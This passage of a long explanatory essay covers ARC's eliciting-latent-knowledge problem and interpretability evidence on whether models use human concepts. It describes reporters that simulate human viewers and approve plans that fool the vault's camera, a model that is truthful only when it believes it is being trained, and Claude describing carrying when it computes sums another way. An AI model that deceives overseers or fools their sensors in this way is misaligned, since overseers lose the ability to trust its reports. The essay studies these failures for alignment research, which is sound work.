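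Only the first three rows are available for training, because viewers can label them reliably. The reporter is needed for the last row. If training produces a human simulator, the search procedure can again choose plans that fool the camera, because the reporter will approve any plan that would fool a viewer.

### The argument in four premises

The argument of Christiano and colleagues runs through much of a long report. It can be reduced to four premises and a conclusion:

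1. A predictor may make its predictions with latent variables that are not human concepts.
2. A plain human question still has a correct answer in terms of those variables.
3. The labels that people can supply fit the human simulator as well as they fit the direct translator.
4. No known training preference reliably selects the direct translator.

Therefore, a reporter trained on those labels may give false answers even where the predictor has the information needed for a true one.

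Premise 1 is a claim about what could happen, and the grid of positions is enough to support it. The argument as stated does not depend on whether real networks have such variables, which is an empirical question.

Premise 2 is that a translation map exists. One obviously exists for the grid of positions, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what the map should do in general, or even of why one should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. A direct translator would combine the two correspondences, mapping the predictor's variables to the world and then the world to the human concept.

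A critic could object that a predictor might get the video right without representing the diamond in any form. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases through their informal criteria for what a model "knows". For example, some feature of the predictor's computation should be robustly correlated with the diamond's location, and that correlation should partly explain why the predictor does well. They also expect the predictor to predict well what people say about diamonds, including in hypothetical cases. If it met none of these conditions, a false answer would not count as a failure to elicit its knowledge. The criteria make premise 2 more plausible, but they limit the argument to predictors that satisfy them.

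The labels in premise 3 come from people who watched a video, so a reporter that copies those people perfectly will reproduce every label, including the mistakes. If viewers mislabel 3 of 10,000 examples, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 9,997, so training would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, partly because there are plausible ways to reduce them and partly because the problem remains without them. With perfect labels, the two reporters score the same, so comparing their answers with the labels cannot distinguish them.

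Premise 3 could fail if the labels come from someone who knows more than the viewers do. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers and then report what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while a viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied this viewer would not match the operator's label, but a direct translator would.

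However, a better human simulator would also answer correctly. It could do the best inference possible in the human net, checking all hundred vulnerabilities where a real viewer thinks of three. It would miss the operator's trick only if the predictor missed it too, in which case the direct translator would also fail. The two reporters would still disagree about an attack that no person could have devised, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that physicists have not discovered. No human operator could supply labels for that case on purpose. Better labels therefore require a better human simulator, but they do not rule one out.

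Premise 4 concerns which reporter training produces when more than one fits the labels. Training methods often favour some solutions over others, for instance simpler ones. Christiano and colleagues considered preferences for reporters that are simple, fast or consistent across inputs, and for each they described a possible predictor for which training could still produce the human simulator. They are more confident about some of these counterexamples than others, so premise 4 is the most likely of the four to change with further research.

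Premises 1 and 4 are also connected, because the mismatch makes honest translation more complicated, which can remove the translator's advantage in simplicity. If the predictor had a single node for "the diamond is in the room", translation would mean reading one number, while simulating a viewer would mean reproducing a whole human model of the world. A mild preference for simplicity would then probably select the translator. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such a case would be relatively easy, although one would still have to rule out a node for "people think the diamond is in the room".

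### What a possible case can establish

The conclusion is only that a reporter may fail to translate, because Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can then argue that this world is inconsistent or that training would go well there. If the breaker's case survives, the builder has to find another proposal. The breaker does not have to show that the case is probable.

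One counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, so if the premises hold, a reporter that performs well on every case viewers can check may still give false answers elsewhere. Relying on the reporter therefore requires another reason to trust it, such as a fact about which reporter training produces when several fit the labels equally well.

The argument doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find a human simulator or a reporter that translates. They call it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already understands the situation. The argument also doesn't show that every training method would fail, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

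The report gives two main reasons for concentrating on the worst case. A method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to develop another. And researchers can test many proposals on paper in the time one experiment takes. These are good reasons to study a possible failure, but they are not evidence that it will happen. According to the report, people who are optimistic about AI safety in practice tend to expect either that honest answers will be easy to train, or that weaker systems, whose work people can check in small pieces, will be enough to get through the dangerous period. The four premises do not rule out either expectation.

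Another objection to using Bayes nets is that no large neural network is known to consist of a single one. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real predictor would probably mix heuristics, several kinds of model and methods nobody has thought of. They reply that it would be odd for a training method to succeed on such messy predictors and fail on a Bayes net, where it is at least clear what an honest reporter should do. They do think messiness could affect how large a model can get before problems appear. As a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for messy networks of up to a trillion, because most of a messy network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

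The reply is reasonable for a method meant to work in every case. It is weaker for predicting how today's networks behave, because a property of real networks that the Bayes-net model omits could make translation easier.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues use *ontology identification* for the special case in which a predictor does inference in a model that somehow corresponds to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They treat it as one part of eliciting latent knowledge. Another part concerns predictors that do further learning or planning internally. In 2021 they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

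The standard example of a mismatch is a predictor that works at a lower level than people do. It might track atoms while people think about solid objects and ordinary fluids, or use a theory of vibrating strings while people use the standard model of particle physics. The grid of positions is a simple version of this. Christiano and colleagues don't consider such cases very likely, and they suspect that this kind of mismatch would be unusually manageable if it did occur. Scientists have long experience working out how one level of description gives rise to another, and the right translation might be fairly easy to pick out.

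A predictor could also work at a higher level, making long-term forecasts from sociological principles that people don't know. These principles might describe how ideas spread through a population without referring to what any individual believes or wants. One could still derive facts about individuals from them. The predictor should even be good at predicting what individuals will say, since it can observe speech. This could favor the human simulator. If someone asked whether a particular person was content, a reporter could find a prediction that the person will say "I'm fine" much more easily than it could work out the person's state of mind.

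Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones and might not look like abstractions to us at all. They suggest, for example, that a predictor might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about the world, or work directly from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. They add that most of their concern is about models for which we have no convenient language, so any example they could describe clearly would be slightly misleading.

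The messy kind of mismatch is hard to assess because it is supposed to resist description. For a lower-level mismatch, one can write the translation as a loop over positions and discuss how long the program would be, but nobody can do that for a messy one. The main support that Christiano and colleagues give is the state of interpretability research in 2021, when researchers recognised some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others. This is compatible with an alien ontology, but they acknowledge that it is equally compatible with familiar concepts that researchers had not yet found. They call the optimistic view plausible and object only to being confident in it.

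### Why the questions are so plain

Although Christiano and colleagues worry that a model may represent the world in concepts alien to humans, they ask only narrow questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A question is narrow if a person already understands it and the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one, the diamond is gone. If someone replaces it one carbon atom at a time over many years, reasonable people can disagree about whether it is still there, and either answer is acceptable.

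Restricting the problem to clear-cut questions removes an excuse for strange answers. When a reporter gives a strange answer to a borderline question, its designers can say that the concept was vague or that the predictor represents the matter differently, but they can't say this when the question is whether a diamond was stolen. The human simulator gives false answers even to clear-cut questions, so those questions are enough to show that a training method fails.

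In another example, the predictor describes the world through physical fields, and nothing in its description stays the same from one minute to the next. Someone asks it, through a reporter, whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. Christiano and colleagues say the reporter should answer "yes" if nobody has touched the chair. If someone had swapped it for a carefully chosen identical one, it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The reporter needs to distinguish the ordinary reason why the chair looks unchanged from an unusual one, and it can do this without a theory of identity over time.

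The same test applies to human theories that are wrong. People might blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while a predictor models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "there was miasma" is an acceptable answer, because people use the word for whatever actually causes such clusters of illness. If someone had poisoned the guests, the same answer would be false. Christiano and colleagues regard miasma as a fuzzy case and would not use it as a counterexample, but the example shows that they do not require a reporter to teach people better concepts.

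They also think narrow questions have a good chance of being enough for safety. An AI system that kept people alive, healthy and free to think could leave harder questions, such as what kind of future is best, to wiser people later. If it ever became unclear whether people were still alive and well, something would already have gone wrong. This hope depends on assumptions, some of which the report lists, including that it is relatively easy to keep people safe while an AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf. The argument about reporters doesn't need those assumptions, because a false answer about the diamond is a failure whether or not they hold.

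### A part-of-speech probe and a SmartVault reporter

People can judge a part-of-speech probe's answers much more easily than a SmartVault reporter's. The hard cases for parts of speech are words such as "like" and "well" in casual speech. A trained annotator can label them by consulting the guidelines, and two annotators who disagree can discuss the sentence in front of them. In the SmartVault, the hard cases are hard because the video leaves out the relevant fact. A second viewer would see the same misleading video, so asking more people would not help.

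The two kinds of label also differ in what makes them correct. Whether "like" counts as an interjection depends partly on the annotation scheme, which a linguist can change if it proves awkward. The diamond's location doesn't depend on any scheme, so every viewer could agree that it is in the room and be wrong. An accuracy score based on their labels would then measure agreement with the viewers, and a human simulator would score perfectly.

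One mislabelled word in a hundred hardly affects a linguist's conclusions, but a reporter that is rarely wrong can still be wrong about the plan the vault carries out, because the vault's search procedure compares a great many plans. Suppose the search tries a million plans and the reporter wrongly approves one in ten thousand. It would then approve a hundred bad plans, and if those plans also produce the best-looking videos, the search will pick one of them.

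A linguist can report a mismatch as a finding. When BERT's unsupervised classes grouped small numbers with ordinals, researchers learned something about BERT, and people could still use the annotators' categories as before. An overseer, however, may be unable to notice a mismatch, because a human simulator gives its false answers in familiar human terms.

### Where the problem came from

Researchers discussed mismatched ontologies well before anyone proposed training a reporter. De Blanc gave the example of an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not represent atoms as distinct objects.

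As a remedy, de Blanc proposed a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, applying φ and then U gives a value for each new state. Like a direct translator, φ maps from the unfamiliar model to the familiar one. De Blanc chose φ together with a second map from the old model to the new. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should match the original model's own prediction as closely as possible.

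He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the computed map matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal translated cleanly, since only the right-hand end had any value after translation. A goal of standing at the old second location would have become less clear-cut, because the middle of the new corridor would have counted as about half right.

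De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was computationally intractable for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues say de Blanc's paper is the first account of ontology identification they know of, but they think counterexamples like their own would defeat its method.

The term "ontology identification" became common among researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis at the University of Tartu, argued that the term covered many problems of unequal difficulty. Some involve a change in the level of detail, and others a change of physical or social context. The three kinds of mismatch in the 2021 report also differ in difficulty, although the messy kind does not fit either category very well.

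In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth formulated the *pointers problem*, the problem of finding which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's own model. People's goals concern things in their own models, such as diamonds, so someone who wants an AI to pursue those goals has to find the corresponding variables. Christiano and colleagues call this essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They also cite an earlier discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Institute, that contains essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator, though Yudkowsky put more emphasis on mistakes in the labels. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the 2021 report, describes the main contribution of Christiano and colleagues as presenting many possible approaches and a more precise account of why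 the problem seems difficult.

### What the Center has said since

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that might solve the problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, counting honourable mentions. It then looked for a solution that would not depend on finding the predictor's variables for "diamond". Its November 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same vault example and has the same aim of distinguishing a diamond that stays from one that only appears to. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* involves working out why a model's results normally look good and flagging any case in which they look good for a different reason. For example, a diamond usually appears on camera because it is there, so the method is meant to flag a case in which the same picture comes from a recording.

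The idea has proved hard to make precise. David Matolcsi, who had worked on it at the Center, described the obstacles in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), part of a series of critical posts. The Center recommended the series in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by a staff member in a personal capacity, says that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". The Center first wants to learn how to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without relying on samples of its inputs and outputs. It has a method that does this more efficiently than sampling for a simple kind of network, averaged over random settings of the weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure,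 and the account says that the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use that structure.

The same account still calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem". This is the SmartVault problem in more general terms. The author says the most neglected part of the Center's agenda is the wider question of what to align an AI system to, and expects it will be years before anyone can test methods for addressing it.

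Christiano returned to lead the Center in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour elsewhere, and then train against those predictions. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

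Christiano also mentions that such explanations could help define a training objective in terms of what causes people's observations. In the vault example, the objective would then refer to the diamond instead of its picture. The Center has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle. He now estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. That figure covers many kinds of failure, and he gives no separate estimate for reporters that simulate people.

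## Evidence that models use variables people do not

The grid of positions shows only that a predictor could use latent variables that are not human concepts, so the argument's first premise is possible. Evidence about real networks comes mostly from games, arithmetic and planetary motion, where people already know which variables they would use, such as the discs on the board, the digit to carry or the pull of the sun. Researchers can look for each of these variables in a network.

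The results so far show three degrees of mismatch. In the mildest cases, a network has the human concept but encodes it in a way nobody expected. In more serious cases, the network reaches its answer by a procedure that people don't use but can still describe in their own terms. In the worst cases, researchers look for the variable a person would use and find nothing that corresponds to it.

### A board stored as "mine" and "yours"

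In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares such as "F4, F5, E6", without the rules or any description of the board, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

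Memorised games cannot explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that began with one of them, C5. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Depending on the layer, linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

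Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so black was "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. Their lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Error (%) |
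|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0 |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4 |

A four-move opening shows why the labels matter so much. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. The players then choose F4, F5, E6 and D3, all of which are legal. The black disc on F4 and the white disc on D5 keep their colours throughout. Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

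| Move | Player | Black disc on F4 | White disc on D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. F4 | Black | +1 | −1 |
| 2. F5 | White | −1 | +1 |
| 3. E6 | Black | +1 | −1 |
| 4. D3 | White | −1 | +1 |

Both columns average zero. A linear probe for "black" has to multiply the stored number by a fixed weight, and any weight gives the right sign on two moves and the wrong sign on the other two. A probe for "mine" can read the number directly. The disc on E5 shows the opposite pattern. The players keep recapturing it, so it is black after the first move, white after the second and black again after the third, but it counts as "mine" all three times.

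Multiplying the stored number by +1 on odd moves and by −1 on even moves recovers the colour. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot multiply two quantities, but a hidden layer can approximate the product. This would explain why the larger probes of Li and colleagues worked. Much of the linear probes' success probably came from empty squares, which are easy to recognise because a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

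The network also uses this code to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues shifted its activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction for a single square, as if that disc had changed colour. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without this change to the activations.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* repeated the probing in 2023 and got similar results, with accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% for "mine" and "yours", depending on the layer. The linear probe worked even on a network with one layer. However, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the board right, so it does not seem to rely only on the board to find them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough once few squares are empty.

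This mismatch is mild. The translation between the model's variables and black and white can be stated in one sentence, and "mine" is a familiar concept to Othello players, who think about which discs are their own. But someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. Nanda and colleagues give this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

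### Adding without carrying

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the last digits to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1 to the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, does the same sum. They built a substitute for the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret. They then mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

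Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer: features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes the last digit: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The account includes no step for carrying the 1, which people use when they add on paper.

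When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in that longer conversation and found the same features. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately.

The model's explanation describes what a person would have done, as a human simulator's would. The example is imperfect because nobody had trained the model to report on its internal state, and a question about its own method is less clear-cut than one about a diamond. But it shows that a model can be able to use a human concept in conversation while computing the answer some other way.

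A direct translator would have little trouble here. If the feature for "6 plus 9" is active, the last digits add up to 15, so a person would carry 1. Lindsey and colleagues also showed that the feature affects the model's output, even outside sums. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the cases they published are successes.

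Other models add with variables that are further from anything in a classroom. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters and found that they place the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix. A number *a* has a position along a line and a position on each of several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

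Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

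To test whether the models rely on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model the wrong first number, then replaced its activation. Inserting the real activation for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. The helix did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a general-purpose summary of the activation with the same number of components worked better. The models probably represent numbers with further structure that the helix leaves out.

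Carrying does seem to have a counterpart in some models, but not quite the one in the textbooks. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers. They found that its activations vary smoothly with what they call the *carry potential*, which for a given column is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The digit to carry is the whole-number part, 1, and the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

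Rounding the potential Φ down gives the human concept, the carry, but the discarded fraction indicates when the network is likely to make an error. Wen and colleagues model the network's estimate of Φ as slightly noisy, so a potential just below 2 is sometimes estimated as above 2, which makes the answer wrong by one. As this predicts, the network's errors cluster near such thresholds. A probe trained on the labels 0, 1 and 2 could identify every carry correctly without capturing the fraction.

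It is less certain that networks use the carries that probes find. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then tried to change the carry by swapping parts of activations between problems matched so that a successful swap would change exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version. Copying activations directly between problems never worked.

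Dalton does not claim to know why. The model may spread the carry over many places or encode it nonlinearly, the swaps may have targeted the wrong places, or the model may not add by carrying. If the model does not add by carrying, the carry resembles nouns in LLaMA, which a probe can find even though no SAE feature is reserved for them.

### Orbits without Newton

Seventeenth-century astronomy provides two ways to predict a planet. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so one can fit an ellipse to past positions and follow the curve. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

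F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's variables. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² > 0.9999).

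Their test does not read activations as a probe does. It looks at how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Under Newtonian mechanics, everything about a planet's future follows from its *state*: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the state as the quantity to predict, and trained a separate copy of the network further on each. For any two inputs *x* and *x′*, they could then measure how alike the copies' predictions were:

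similarity(x, x′) = − average over datasets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

Here m_D is the copy trained on dataset D. If the network generalises from the Newtonian state, each copy should make nearly the same prediction for two inputs with nearly the same state. For comparison, the researchers fitted simple models that received the true state as input. The network did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

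They then trained the network further on true force magnitudes from simulated solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that the network's new predictions followed. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance to the sun. The same program recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple model that had access to the true state, so the procedure was capable of finding it.

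Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks, rather than an alien physics. If so, it may have no single variable for "force", in human terms or any other. Christiano and colleagues would not count its absence as a failure to elicit knowledge, because a network can predict positions without knowing the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also explored a more familiar possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, without being told that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places, and had only partly learned this. A linear probe recovered positions from its symbol embeddings with an R² of about 0.86. A network that represents positions imprecisely will have trouble computing distances,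 and even more trouble computing a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on simpler orbits, giving them positions as ordinary numbers with some noise added. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed it for both Newton's variables and Kepler's:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
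|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The networks given a long history encoded ellipses almost perfectly and predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The ellipse is also a human concept, though an older one than the researchers first looked for.

This does not show that the original network used ellipses, since the new ones had different inputs and an easier task. Liu and colleagues also did not alter the activations to see whether the predictions would change. Decoding force is less impressive than it sounds, because the sun's pull in these simulations depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. But comparing the two kinds of network still shows that the variables that are easiest to find depend on how much of the past a network receives as input, so training on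 the same physics does not by itself determine a network's ontology.

### What a failed search can show

A search for a variable can fail because the network encodes it in an unexpected way, as Othello-GPT does with colours, or because the network uses a different human concept, as the ellipse-fitting networks seem to. The network may also have only a patchwork of shortcuts, or it may have a variable that people lack. Only the last is the "messy" mismatch that Christiano and colleagues worry about most, and a failed search doesn't show which explanation is right. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs someone to specify the variables in advance, so it can reject a candidate without showing what the network uses instead.

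Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same game. A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly, but Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on Othello and found that they generalised poorly from the state of the board. The networks were not identical, but the tests also measure different things. A probe shows only that the board can be found somewhere in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues' test measures whether the network relies on the board when learning something new.

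Vafa and colleagues found part of what their Othello networks relied on. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. On a measure of how well a network distinguishes boards, their transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. This makes sense because the network's only task was to predict legal moves, and tracking differences that don't affect the next move would help little with that.

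Yet the transformer had kept some information about the board. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on the task from scratch. Like most of the clusters in BERT, the legal-move grouping is easy for people to understand once someone has thought of it.

If this pattern is general, it matters for the SmartVault. Training a predictor only on video mainly favors distinctions that affect the video. The difference between no theft and a theft that never shows up on camera would be like the difference between two boards with the same legal moves. Christiano and colleagues rely on the predictor having to account for tampering to predict the video correctly, and that reasoning is strongest when different kinds of tampering produce different video.

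No documented case clearly shows a variable that works well for a network and that people cannot express. This absence is only weak evidence against a messy mismatch, because such a mismatch would be hard to describe.

### Do networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If all good predictors did represent the world in much the same way, models would be less likely to use variables that people do not.

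In one of their main measures, Huh and colleagues use a collection of photographs with captions. For each photograph, they find the *k* others whose activations are closest to it in a vision model, do the same for its caption in a language model, and calculate the fraction of items that appear on both lists. If each list has ten items and three are on both, the overlap is 0.3. Chance alone would give *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* pairs, or 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,001 pairs. They found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

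Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these scores can rise for reasons unrelated to how similar the representations are. Wider networks have longer activations, which raises the expected score even for unrelated data. Deeper networks have more layers, so comparing every pair of layers and reporting the best match gives more chances of finding a high score by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, recomputed the score many times, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the global convergence then disappeared, but the models still matched on which items are near each other, though not on how near.

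More recently, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend between size and global similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed layer instead, the trend with size kept its sign after correction. They conclude that whether models converge globally remains an open question.

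Attempts to settle the question with other measures have had similar problems. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence in a global structure, the *minimum spanning tree*, which links all the items with the shortest possible total length of connections. But the tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the connections two models share, so the measure mostly repeats the comparison of neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports evidence against convergence, finding that neighbour overlap drops sharply on larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the ten nearest items being closer together in a larger collection, which makes the comparison more demanding.

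There is good evidence that capable models agree on which things are similar, but it is much less clear what they are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends this claim to the human brain, but says there is no consensus about what the target is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the convergence. The models might instead share a statistical model of their data, or some of the apparent agreement might be spurious.

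Even if all networks converged on the same representations, those representations could still differ from people's. Copies of Othello-GPT consistently use "mine" and "yours", which didn't help researchers probing for black and white. Inferring that models share human concepts takes a further claim, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which people and capable models arrive at the same high-level concepts. Agreement between models about which inputs are similar is also little evidence of which variables they use. Two models could both place a photograph of a diamond near one of a sapphire without either having a variable for whether the diamond is real.

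### Concepts inherited from text

A more direct objection to the first premise is that the leading models learn largely from human writing. To predict what people write about thefts and diamonds, a model has to track thefts and diamonds, so it should learn human concepts.

Lindsey and colleagues found good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes uses human concepts as intermediate variables. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and features for Texas are active in between, although the sentence never mentions Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". When the model read a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, features for the disorder preeclampsia became active, although the word didn't appear in the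 text. Suppressing them changed which symptom the model suggested asking about.

These examples are biased towards concepts that people recognise, because people name the features by looking at the text that activates them. The substitute model also leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. Still, the examples show much more than a probe can, and they make it hard to argue that a language model's ontology is entirely alien.

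Claude's training data contains many descriptions of carrying, and Claude can give one on request, but the addition study found that it does sums another way. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The models' estimates of the force at the other moments were mostly poor, even though Newton's law appears in countless texts. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out, and newer models might do better. But the presence of a concept in training text clearly does not ensure that a model will use it.

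The objection also does not apply to predictors that learn from something other than text. GraphCast learned from weather data and Othello-GPT from lists of moves, and the SmartVault's predictor would learn at least partly from video. Human concepts can still arise without human text, but inheritance cannot explain them in that case. For example, researchers have found recognisable chess concepts in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

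The objection makes it more plausible that a language model's activations contain a variable for "the diamond is in the room", which would make honest translation simpler. But human text is also full of what people say and believe after seeing misleading evidence, so training on it makes a human simulator simpler too.

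## When one model's variables can be translated into another's

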